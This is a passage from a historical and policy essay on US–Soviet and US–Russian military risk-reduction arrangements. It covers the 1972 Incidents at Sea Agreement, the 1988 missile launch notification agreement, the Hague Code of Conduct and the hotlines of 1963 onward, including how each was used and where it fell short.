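The agreement sets rules for how captains and pilots behave near the other side's forces. Ships must take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvring where sea traffic is heavy. A ship watching another must keep far enough away not to embarrass or endanger it. Ships must also avoid hindering operations such as flying from an aircraft carrier. A carrier has to hold a steady course while its planes take off and land, so a ship that cut across its bow could stop the flying.

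Other rules cover behaviour that a nervous crew might mistake for the start of an attack. Neither side may simulate an attack on the other's ships or aircraft, launch objects toward its ships, or shine lights on a ship's bridge, which could dazzle the officers steering it. Pilots must approach with great caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

Ships manoeuvring near each other must use accepted international signals, and the two navies added some of their own. The signal IR 1, for instance, meant "I am engaged in oceanographic operations." Crews could therefore explain an odd course or a trailing cable without sharing a language or asking anyone ashore.

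Each side gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities and sends information about incidents through naval attachés, the officers who represent their navies at embassies. Naval officers therefore handled complaints, whereas an American hotline message under the 1971 agreement needed the president's approval.

The yearly meeting produced new rules almost immediately. Vice Admiral John Philip Weinel led the American delegation at the first review, which opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* quotes his instructions to the delegates, who were to take no interest in secrets and to "admit to yourselves that the Russians could be right." The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. He later admitted that he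 never understood why he said this. Alekseyev told people for the rest of the visit how honest Weinel was.

On 22 May the two governments signed a protocol that grew out of this meeting. Each promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. The original rules had protected warships and naval auxiliaries, but merchant crews were even less able to tell a mock attack from a real one. The Federation of American Scientists and Pedrozo describe a pledge limited to simulated attacks, though some later accounts say the protocol extended the whole agreement to merchant ships.

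### Distances, submarines and coastal waters

Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to set a minimum distance for approaching ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, and wanted general rules of conduct based on the international rules for avoiding collisions. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. They did, but Moss reported more than 45 years later that they had not settled it. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament, was still complaining that the agreement set no minimum distance.

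One argument for a fixed distance limit is that "unsafe" is hard to define during an encounter. Standing orders oblige American captains to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and Moss asks when a fast, low pass by an attack aircraft shows such intent. Radar and satellite navigation have also made distances much easier to measure than they were in 1972. But a pilot could repeatedly fly up to the limit and claim to have obeyed the rules, and two ships in a crowded strait may have good reason to pass closer than the limit allows.

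General rules leave a lot of room for argument, and even a notice sent on time can start a dispute if the parties disagree about the hours it covers. In October 2021, a Russian destroyer came within about 65 yards of the American destroyer Chafee in the Sea of Japan while the Chafee was preparing for flight operations. In a statement carried by Seapower, the US Navy called the Russian defence ministry's account false but described the encounter as "safe and professional." Russia had issued a warning notice for the area, but the Navy said it applied only to a later part of the day.

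Submarines were a harder problem because they are valuable only while hidden. The agreement requires a warning to other vessels when submarines are exercising nearby, but it has no rules for submarines that meet underwater. A rule for these meetings would have been hard to use, because an American captain who complained about a Soviet submarine would have revealed that the Americans had been able to follow it.

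The agreement also does not cover territorial waters, the coastal belt that a state controls. The two governments disagreed about what foreign warships could do there, which led in 1988 to one of the decade's most serious naval confrontations.

### One complaint, from the Barents Sea to Moscow

In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent a tank landing ship, the Harlan County, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* describes the resulting dispute. The Americans claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the 1972 rules six times between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. After the protest, the Americans counted two more incidents, on 20 and 26 April.

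The next yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it. Because of Afghanistan, civilian officials at the Pentagon had already considered delaying the review or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley wrote to one of them, Assistant Secretary of Defense David McGiffert, and recommended approving a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one.

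A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against skipping the meeting. Cifrino warned that the Soviets could then claim that Washington had breached the agreement and that it had to be renegotiated. Cifrino also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so the Harlan County incidents were a reason to attend. Cifrino's advice prevailed, and about two weeks later an American delegation was in Moscow discussing the incidents.

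The Americans found another way to show their anger, which was to limit the social events and leave the working sessions intact. At earlier reviews the hosts had taken their guests on tours and given lavish dinners, but in 1980 the American delegation declined the grander events outside the capital. This annoyed the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan. The plainer entertainment continued under President Reagan. The Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 their hosts took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia.

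The case also shows the limits of the procedure. The attaché provided a fast channel, but the incidents continued after the protest. The review came within a month only by chance. A captain harassed in June might have waited most of a year for the admirals to discuss it. The Soviets could also have brought a complaint, since the rules on keeping a safe distance apply equally to a ship that has come to watch an exercise.

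### How much the incidents declined

Most commentators on the numbers describe a large fall in incidents. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far rarer than before and just after the agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Winkler writes that they dropped substantially in the first decade. Pedrozo goes further and says the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe conduct for forty years, which is hard to reconcile with eight alleged violations against one landing ship in a single month.

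These are one side's judgements, not yearly counts. Lehman ran the navy that collected the American reports and had reason to present its diplomacy as a success. A Soviet count of the same encounters would have included American conduct that American captains saw no reason to report.

Even the American reports are incomplete. In the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a fleet-wide order, Vice Admiral W. R. Merz told commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russia. Regulations required a report of each violation within 15 days. But crews were judging encounters by whether the other side had behaved safely and professionally, and an encounter can meet that standard and still break the 1972 rules. Commanders could also miss a violation that left nothing to photograph, such as a simulated attack from beyond visual range. Merz told them to report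 doubtful cases so that headquarters could assess them before the next yearly consultations. If they obeyed, the number of recorded violations would have risen even if Russian crews had not changed their behavior.

Merz also explained in the order that the numbers mattered because an incomplete picture "constrains our position" at the consultations. Each navy wants to arrive with a full list of grievances, so it has a reason to count generously just before a meeting. This makes its totals a poor measure of danger.

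If the true number did fall after 1972, several other changes could explain part of it. American involvement in the Vietnam War, which had helped to bring the navies together, was ending. Relations between the two governments were improving. Soviet captains were gaining experience, which matters if poor ship handling caused some of the early collisions, as Griffiths believes. In October 1972 governments also signed new international regulations for preventing collisions, and both navies adopted them as their standard. The number of encounters also changed. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support their allies, creating far more chances for a collision than in a quiet month. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per encounter, which nobody seems to have published.

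Better evidence comes from specific practices that changed after one side complained. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review, "and those practices stopped." He added that the Soviets had objected to the way American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, and that the Americans had changed their procedures. The second claim is more persuasive, because an official who wanted only to praise the Navy had no need to mention that it had given the Soviets grounds for complaint.

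### An airliner, a submarine and a shoving match

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean airliner KAL 007 west of Sakhalin Island. As American and Japanese ships searched for the wreckage, the Soviet Navy tried to interfere. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth later called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement." The Americans protested as the agreement prescribed. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who had backed a postponement in 1980 and now commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out," and said that they stopped.

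According to Kurth, the Soviet delegation at the 1984 review discussed its conduct openly and did everything it could to restore confidence. Winkler relies on the memories of American participants, and Soviet officers may have had other reasons to stop, such as the end of the search. Still, the 1983 protest seems to have worked, although US–Soviet relations were at least as bad as in 1980, when a protest to an attaché in the Harlan County case failed to prevent two more incidents within days.

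In March 1984 a Soviet nuclear-powered submarine collided with the American aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk in the Sea of Japan, after following the carrier underwater. The 1972 rules could do little to prevent this, because signals and lights help crews that can see each other, and the submarine's crew was trying to stay close without being noticed.

The 1988 confrontation was deliberate on both sides. Two American warships entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's coastal waters if they do not threaten it. Moscow regarded the voyage as a military provocation. Two Soviet warships intercepted the American ships and bumped them, causing little damage.

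Griffiths treats this as one of the agreement's best moments. The captains could speak to each other directly during the incident, so each could carry out hostile orders while the other knew what was happening. Four months later, at the yearly consultations, admirals from both navies discussed the bumping with "openness and frankness," while advisers from the foreign ministries listened. The admirals made recommendations to their governments, and a year later the two countries agreed on a common interpretation of innocent passage.

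The agreement had not prevented the collision, and its rules did not cover the waters where it happened. Moss ties the later settlement more closely to the international law of the sea than to the 1972 agreement. But the yearly meeting already existed, so the admirals could use it for a dispute it was not designed to handle. Without it, the two governments would have had to set up new talks while publicly accusing each other.

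### Close passes since 2014 and the missing consultations

The agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved, with Russia taking the Soviet Union's place. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Navy stopped communicating regularly with the Russian Navy. It kept the naval consultations, Copp reported in *Stars and Stripes* in 2016.

In April of that year Russian Su-24 attack aircraft repeatedly flew past the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea. One came within an estimated 30 feet, close enough to raise wakes in the water around the ship. The crew photographed and filmed the passes, so the American delegates had much better evidence than their predecessors in the 1970s. The two navies met on 8 June. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said the Americans had explained there that such behaviour was "just not helpful" and could lead to a collision.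 Copp places the meeting in Naples, but the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) places it in Moscow.

This time the practice did not stop. In February 2017 an Su-24 flew within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft, or within five feet according to some reports. In 2016 Winkler had called the recent passes rare hiccups in a 44-year-old accord, but that description was harder to defend by the end of 2017. The Russian pilots were probably following a policy of showing displeasure at American ships near Russia's coasts, and it is harder for a meeting of naval officers to change a policy than to correct a careless pilot.

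The navies still met in Newport in July 2017, Moscow in July 2018 and Washington in July 2019. They skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). That appears to be the last meeting either navy has announced. Moss also mentions earlier breaks of several years in the yearly reviews.

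American preparations for the annual consultations did not stop immediately when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Merz's order about underreporting, sent on 8 March, less than two weeks after the invasion began, still assumed they would take place. In May, on the agreement's fiftieth anniversary, Winkler expected no celebrations but argued that the negotiators had written the rules for such a time. The navies may have met since then without announcing it. If they have not, the consultations, the longest-running part of the agreement, have lapsed when they are most needed, although the rules of conduct can remain in force without them.

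High-level communication between the two militaries was also suspended in autumn 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). In February 2026 the two governments agreed to restore it, with a direct line between the American commander in Europe and the chief of the Russian General Staff. Such a line could help in a crisis, but it does not replace a yearly meeting where specialists review each encounter.

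### Why the agreement lasted

Griffiths gives most of the credit to the naval officers. In Griffiths's view, sailors of all countries share a professional culture and can discuss a near miss as a problem of ship handling, whereas diplomats would have to defend a national position. A State Department adviser who attended one very sensitive consultation was "utterly amazed at the frankness, professionalism, and objectivity" of the exchanges. Griffiths concludes that officers should lead the delegations, with diplomats as their advisers.

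The events of 1980 complicate this account. The admirals wanted to postpone the review, and Cifrino, a lawyer, persuaded them to go to Moscow. Officers who are good at running a meeting may still be tempted to cancel it when their own ships have been the target. The duty to meet every year helped Cifrino argue against this because it made a cancellation look like a breach.

The Soviet Navy also had its own interests. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Americans saw the agreement as technical while the Soviet Navy saw it as political. Dealing directly with the US Navy set the Soviet Navy apart from the other Soviet services. This would explain why Soviet officers worked so hard to repair the damage in 1984, and it suggests that Moscow valued the prestige of the meetings apart from any safety benefit. Air University's review draws a related lesson from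 Winkler's history, that navies cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it.

Privacy is another common explanation. In private, an admiral could admit a captain's mistake without giving the other side a propaganda victory, which the Americans feared would result from apologising for the false missile alarm of 1979. Griffiths notes that the admirals of 1988 could share professional military information that diplomats could not obtain. But the secrecy was never complete. Lehman discussed the 1983 review at a news conference three weeks later, and both governments made public accusations over the Black Sea bumping, without wrecking the process. Privacy also makes the meetings harder to assess, because outsiders have to rely on the participants' accounts of how well they worked.

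The two fleets were also similar enough to threaten each other in the same ways. By the 1970s both operated around the world, followed each other's ships, and had valuable vessels that the other could harass. A Soviet captain who cut across an American carrier's bow had to expect that an American captain might do the same to a Soviet ship. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which argues against copying the 1972 text for the United States and China, stresses that the Soviet Navy was global.

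The balance between the two fleets probably helped the sides reach an agreement, but it can't fully explain why the agreement lasted. The two navies were still meeting in 2021, long after the Russian fleet had shrunk at the end of the Cold War. The long argument over fixed distances also suggests that the fleets were never perfectly matched. The loss of balance may have affected how ships behaved at sea more than it affected the meetings. Most of the close passes since 2014 took place in the Baltic and Black seas, where American ships come near Russian bases and Russian ships have no comparable reason to approach American bases.

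The agreement also required very little. It did not address the political disputes that brought the ships together, and each government could keep sending them wherever it had before. Neither side had to reveal secrets to comply. When something went wrong, crews from both sides had seen it, so the meetings could start from an event that neither side could deny. An AI version of the agreement that covered failures inside one country's computers would lack this advantage.

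Other governments adopted the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven NATO members besides the United States that signed similar agreements with Moscow. Japan and South Korea signed theirs with Russia in 1993 and 1994. According to Griffiths, nearly all of these countries valued the compulsory yearly meeting as much as the safety rules, because it gave them a non-political way to talk to the Russian Navy. As incidents became rarer, the officers used the meetings to discuss other matters.

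Some copies of the 1972 agreement have had no such meeting. In the 1980s, Greece and Turkey based an understanding on it but left out both the yearly consultations and the arrangements for ships to communicate during an encounter. Griffiths, who promotes such agreements, admits that the copies have varied in effectiveness. The same study finds that a 1998 US–China agreement on naval consultations did nothing to prevent or resolve the fatal collision of two aircraft near Hainan in 2001. The pilots had no agreed radio frequency or signals, and the two militaries had no habit of reviewing incidents candidly afterwards.

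## The 1988 duty to announce missile launches

Under the 1971 and 1972 agreements, neither side had to announce a missile test within its own territory, and a warning to ships about a test over the ocean did not have to mention a missile. The Launch Notification Agreement closed these gaps by requiring notice of every long-range missile launch, whatever its direction.

### How the rule came out of the arms talks

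The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have closed part of the gap. According to the U.S. State Department, it required notice before a party launched several intercontinental missiles, or a single one that would leave its territory. The Soviet Union could still have fired one missile across Siberia unannounced, and the treaty did not require notice of launches from submarines. It never took effect, because President Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

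In November 1982 President Reagan proposed that both sides announce all test launches of intercontinental, submarine-launched and intermediate-range land-based missiles. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss such measures apart from a full treaty on nuclear forces, Alberque and colleagues report. After a break in the talks, the negotiators wrote launch-notice rules into their draft of START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, but START was not ready for signature until 1991. In May 1988, shortly before Reagan was due to meet the Soviet leader in Moscow, the Americans suggested signing the launch rules on their own. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets agreed on Sunday 29 May and handed over a draft very like the American one, and the foreign ministers signed the finished text on 31 May.

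The launch rules probably survived because they were in a separate agreement from START. START expired in December 2009 and its successor, New START, in February 2026, but the 1988 agreement has no end date.

The 1988 text left out the intermediate-range missiles that Reagan had wanted to include. This was probably because the two governments had promised in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 to destroy all their land-based missiles of that class, so neither expected to test them again. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. In 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

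### What a notice contains

Each side must announce "any launch of a strategic ballistic missile," which the agreement defines as an intercontinental missile or one launched from a submarine. The agreement gives no minimum range for an intercontinental missile, but the arms treaties of the period set it at 5,500 kilometres. Each side must send the notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 24 hours ahead and include the planned date, launch area and impact area.

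For a launch from land, the sender names the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, it may name a sea or bay, or just a quarter of an ocean. It must also define the impact area, giving the coordinates either of points along the boundary or of the centre of a circle with a stated radius. The sender decides how large this area is.

A notice stays valid for four days, counting from the planned launch date. The sender doesn't have to report a cancellation, or a delay within those four days.

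Suppose a Russian submarine is due to fire one missile from the Barents Sea at a test range in Kamchatka at 9 a.m. on 10 June. The Moscow centre would have to notify Washington by 9 a.m. on 9 June. The notice might contain the following, with details invented for this example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Launch of a submarine-launched ballistic missile |
| Planned date | 10 June |
| Launch area | Barents Sea |
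| Impact area | Circle of 30 kilometres' radius, centred on 57° N, 162° E |

The Barents Sea covers about 1.4 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of France, so the notice would not help an American submarine find the Russian one. The notice would be valid until the end of 13 June, so Moscow would not have to send another if bad weather delayed the launch until 12 June. A launch on 15 June would need a new notice at least 24 hours ahead. If the navy cancelled the test, American officers might watch for four days and see no launch.

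American satellites would detect the missile after launch, and officers could compare its path with the notice. If the Soviets had given such a notice in March 1980, the American officers tracking two Soviet missiles would have known the expected impact point before the launch. They would still have needed to track the missiles, but they would already have had an explanation to check the paths against.

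The notice leaves out the hour of launch, the type of missile, the number of warheads and the purpose of the flight. It gives neither the submarine's name nor its exact position, and the sender does not have to report afterwards whether the test worked. Under START, each side also had to tell the other which radio frequencies a test missile would use to broadcast its telemetry (the measurements of speed, acceleration and guidance that engineers use to judge a flight) and whether it would encrypt the data. Those rules lapsed with START in 2009, but the 1988 notice is still in use.

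A government could abuse the system by announcing a test and firing an armed missile. The 1988 text also does not limit how many missiles a party may fire in the announced period. Alberque and colleagues criticise a 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan for the same omission, because several launches in one window could raise fears of an attack disguised as a test. A single missile on course for the declared area would be fairly easy to accept, but twenty would cause alarm despite the notice, and officers would have to rely on their sensors.

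### Why the duty is easy to keep

A missile test takes weeks or months of preparation, so the 24-hour deadline is easy to meet. Governments often publicise successful tests anyway, because they want rivals to know that their missiles work.

The sender also doesn't have to judge the risk of war, as it must under the 1971 agreement. It only needs to know whether it is going to launch a missile of a listed type.

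Each side can check the other's notices, because satellites can detect the hot plume of a rocket engine and radars can track the missile toward its target. This also means that a country gives away little by announcing a launch truthfully, since the notice mostly reveals a day early what the other side would soon learn anyway.

Sending a notice takes little political effort. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) describe the notices in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* as "in essence preauthorized," so no senior official has to make a phone call for each one.

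These advantages don't apply to accidental launches, which nobody can announce 24 hours ahead. The 1971 agreement and its secret codes still had to cover missiles that launched by accident or strayed off course.

A correct notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. Norwegian scientists notified the Russian foreign ministry before the 1995 launch of a research rocket that Russian officers mistook for an attack. The message never reached the defence ministry, for reasons that remain unknown. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the warning would probably have reached the right people if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian notification centre. That seems likely, since the defence ministry runs the centre, but someone there would still have had to pass it on.

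A notice may also not be reassuring enough when tensions are very high. When President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special duty regime" at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States postponed an intercontinental missile test. It could have announced the test as usual, but US officials apparently preferred not to rely on Russia reading the notice calmly.

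### The record since 1988

Nobody has published a full count of the notices. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, but this figure includes messages under the INF Treaty, which probably accounted for most of them. The centre's director also gave them yearly totals from 2017 to 2022 for New START, the Hague Code of Conduct and nine other categories, but not for the 1988 agreement.

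Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since the agreement took effect, although they note that most information about compliance is confidential. The lack of complaints is better evidence of compliance here than it is for the 1971 agreement, because the United States would very probably have seen any intercontinental missile that Russia fired without notice. The two governments have publicly accused each other of breaking several other arms agreements, so they had little reason to keep quiet about this one. A few late or faulty notices could still have led to private complaints.

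The agreement faced its hardest political test after 21 February 2023, when Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Russian foreign ministry said the same day that launch notices under the 1988 agreement would continue. But on 29 March Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov appeared to say the opposite. Asked whether the suspension covered warnings of test launches, he answered, "There won't be notifications at all," according to Interfax's *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended*.

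Ryabkov reversed himself a day later, as AP's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023) reported. He said Russia had stopped exchanging information under New START but would still observe the 1988 agreement. That agreement legally requires launch notices, though the Russian state news agency TASS described the continuing notices as voluntary. Ryabkov may have meant only that Russia would voluntarily keep to New START's limits on weapons, which he mentioned in the same sentence.

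The United States kept sending its own New START notices until June 2023, hoping that Russia would resume the exchange, but Russia did not. In October 2023 the Russian foreign ministry again said that Russia was still announcing ballistic missile launches, so the 1988 agreement outlasted New START's data exchanges.

The duty to announce launches remained in force after New START expired on 5 February 2026. The State Department had written in April 2025 that the 1988 agreement applied independently of New START, as did a 1989 agreement under which each side gives at least 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise a year. When New START expired, Washington had not responded to a Russian proposal to keep observing its limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw denied knowing of any informal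 deal to keep them, RFE/RL's *New START* reported.

The clearest public evidence that the notices have continued since February 2026 is a statement by the Russian foreign ministry. On 11 August, the United States and forty other countries called on all governments to announce long-range missile launches at least 24 hours ahead. The ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unfounded and muddled. It said the appeal was not addressed to Russia, explaining that Russia already gives the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis, according to *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

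This is Moscow's own account, given during a dispute. But Washington could have contradicted it, so a false claim about notices sent to the Americans would have been strange. Russia has continued to test missiles. On 28 August its defence ministry announced the launch of a mobile intercontinental missile from Plesetsk in the north-west, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Conducts Mobile ICBM Test* (2026). That public announcement came after the launch and does not show whether a notice had reached Washington the day before.

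### The Oreshnik strike of November 2024

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a conventionally armed Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Moscow had sent Washington an "automatic notification" 30 minutes before the launch, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro through nuclear risk reduction* (2024). A Pentagon spokeswoman, Sabrina Singh, confirmed that a notice had come through nuclear risk reduction channels "briefly before the launch" but would not say how long before, so the 30-minute figure comes only from the Russian side.

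Half an hour's notice would have clearly violated the 1988 agreement if it had applied, but Peskov argued that it did not. TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says* reports him saying that no document obliged Russia to announce the launch because the Oreshnik was an intermediate-range missile. The Pentagon also called it an intermediate-range missile but said Russia had based its design on an intercontinental missile, the RS-26.

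The two governments could have disputed whether the 1988 agreement covered this missile, because the text has no rule for classifying a shorter-range version of an intercontinental missile, but neither seems to have raised the point. As both governments described the missile, the agreement did not require notice of the launch. The duty to announce planned launches in the 1971 agreement probably did not apply either, because the missile was flying toward Ukraine, not the United States.

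Peskov's word "automatic" is harder to interpret. He said that the automatic warning system tracks the Oreshnik because it is a ballistic missile, which explains why the Americans would see the launch but not how Russia came to send the notice. He may have meant that the Russian centre sent it under a standing procedure, without a new decision by Putin. But he also called the notice a responsible step that Russia did not have to take, which suggests that someone chose to send it.

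Washington must already have known that Russia might use an experimental missile, since an American official told Semafor that the United States had briefed Ukraine and other allies about the possibility in the preceding days, "to help them prepare." The notice could add the timing and some assurance that the missile the Americans were about to detect was not the start of an attack on NATO, and half an hour was enough for that. A full day's notice would have given Ukraine time to clear the target area, which Russia had an obvious military reason to prevent.

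The 1988 duty therefore applies to a routine test that ends on an empty range in Kamchatka, but not to a live strike with a new missile during a European war. Defining a trigger by a type of hardware makes the rule easy to apply but leaves gaps when the hardware changes. In this case Russia chose to give notice anyway, through a channel its officers already used every day, but the agreement does not oblige it to do so again.

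### The joint warning centre

The two governments have tried to go further. In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to work toward a continuous exchange of information from their missile warning systems. Their joint statement, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1998), also raised the possibility of a jointly run centre. A June 2000 memorandum placed this Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, with 16 Americans and 19 Russians to share round-the-clock duty.

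Launch notices state what the sender intends to do, but they don't help when a warning system reports missiles that don't exist, as happened in 1979 and 1983. At the planned centre in Moscow, officers would have compared what both countries' sensors were detecting, so an officer who saw such a report could have asked a colleague in the same room whether the other system showed the missiles too. The answer would not have been conclusive, since a government planning an attack could feed the centre false data, but it would have come faster than a hotline message. The plan also covered launches by other countries, like that of the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

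In December 2000 the two sides signed a further memorandum on notices before and after launches. It covered space rockets and any ballistic missile that would travel more than 500 kilometres in both distance and altitude, which would have included most intermediate-range missiles. The launching side would have had to confirm each launch within 48 hours.

Neither plan came into operation. Alberque and colleagues write that talks stalled in 2001, when the new Bush administration put missile defence first, and that the two sides also argued over money, taxes and legal liability. Russia later refused to go ahead while the United States was building missile defences with NATO in Europe. Talks continued under President Obama, but the governments gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty. The 1988 agreement had not required a building, a budget for foreign staff or a settlement of the missile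 defence dispute.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, extended launch notices to many more countries. Its members agree to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general class of the vehicle, the planned period, the launch area and the direction. They also exchange yearly declarations about their missile and space programmes. The commitments are political, not legally binding, and the Code sets no minimum notice period. It has 145 participating countries, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

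The Hague Code of Conduct has a much weaker record than the 1988 agreement. The United States did not send notices at first because it wanted to settle its separate arrangements with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008. Arab News reported that Russia complained that the United States was not announcing its missile tests and that about half the members were not filing their yearly declarations. According to The Moscow Times, the United States promised in 2010 to announce its commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority of" its long-range missile launches. That wording left room for exceptions, which the 1988 agreement does not allow.

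Notices have become more common since then. The American centre sent 46 under the Code in 2017 and 114 in 2022. It received none in 2017 or 2018 but 66 in 2022, though the zeros may partly reflect how members routed their messages. Notices under the Code are confidential, so outsiders can't compare these totals with the number of launches.

In a two-party agreement, each side knows which notices it should receive and can withhold its own if the other stops. A missing notice is easier to overlook under the Hague Code, which has 145 member countries, most of them without long-range missiles. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) recounts that the 41-country appeal of August 2026 followed a Chinese submarine missile test. According to Washington, China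 gave notice only a few hours before that test. In the text published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry, the signatories asked for notices that contain the same information as a Hague Code notice and arrive 24 hours before launch, as under the 1988 agreement.

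## Hotlines and notification centres

An emergency warning may have to reach the other side within minutes. It passes through several people in both countries, from the person who sees the event to the person who could order a response, and it can fail at any step.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A crew, duty officer or operator | They miss the event or misunderstand it |
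| Decision to tell | Officials in the country that knows | They stay silent or take too long to decide |
| Transmission | The operators of the line | The equipment is slow, broken or cut off |
| Relay | Officials in the receiving country | The message stops in the wrong office |
| Belief | The person who could order a response | That person takes the message for a trick or a mistake |

Governments build hotlines and notification centres mainly to improve the transmission of messages, though an agreement can also help get messages to the right people by specifying who must receive them. A faster line would have made no difference in November 1979, when American officers recognised a false alarm within minutes but nobody in Washington decided to tell Moscow.

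### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office and not stop to chat with a girl.

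In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested to American officials that Washington and Moscow set up a direct link. Negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). In June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum setting up the link. Under the text published by FAS as *Memorandum of Understanding*, each government must keep the link working on its own territory and ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of any message from the other leader. Moscow writes in Russian and Washington in English, so each sender controls its exact wording and each receiver has to translate.

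The planners first considered a telephone but chose teleprinters, which print typed messages sent over a wire. Simon and Simon explain that a leader on the telephone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or decide too quickly, and an interpreter might make a mistake. Written messages gave both sides time to think. The main cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. On 30 August 1963, American operators sent the first test message, the "quick brown fox" typing exercise, which uses every letter of the English alphabet, according to Space War's *Moscow calling*.

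On 30 September 1971, the day they signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to make the hotline harder to break by adding two satellite circuits, with several terminals in each country. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the circuits did not enter service until January 1978. Before then, an urgent warning under the Accidents Measures Agreement would have had to use the old cable or the radio link.

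Another agreement, signed in 1984, added facsimile machines so that leaders could send maps and charts. It also gave the operators a separate typed line for coordinating each transmission, according to the text published by the U.S. State Department. Email followed in 2008. Miller cites a 1991 warning by the strategic analyst Desmond Ball that the hotline could not keep the capitals connected throughout a nuclear exchange. This would be a grave weakness if leaders needed the line to stop a war, but it matters less for a warning about a single accident, when both capitals are probably intact.

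### A warning about American aircraft in 1967

For nearly four years the two sides used the hotline only to exchange New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a collection of declassified messages. On 5 June 1967 war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive message. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, he had the line extended to the White House. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days.

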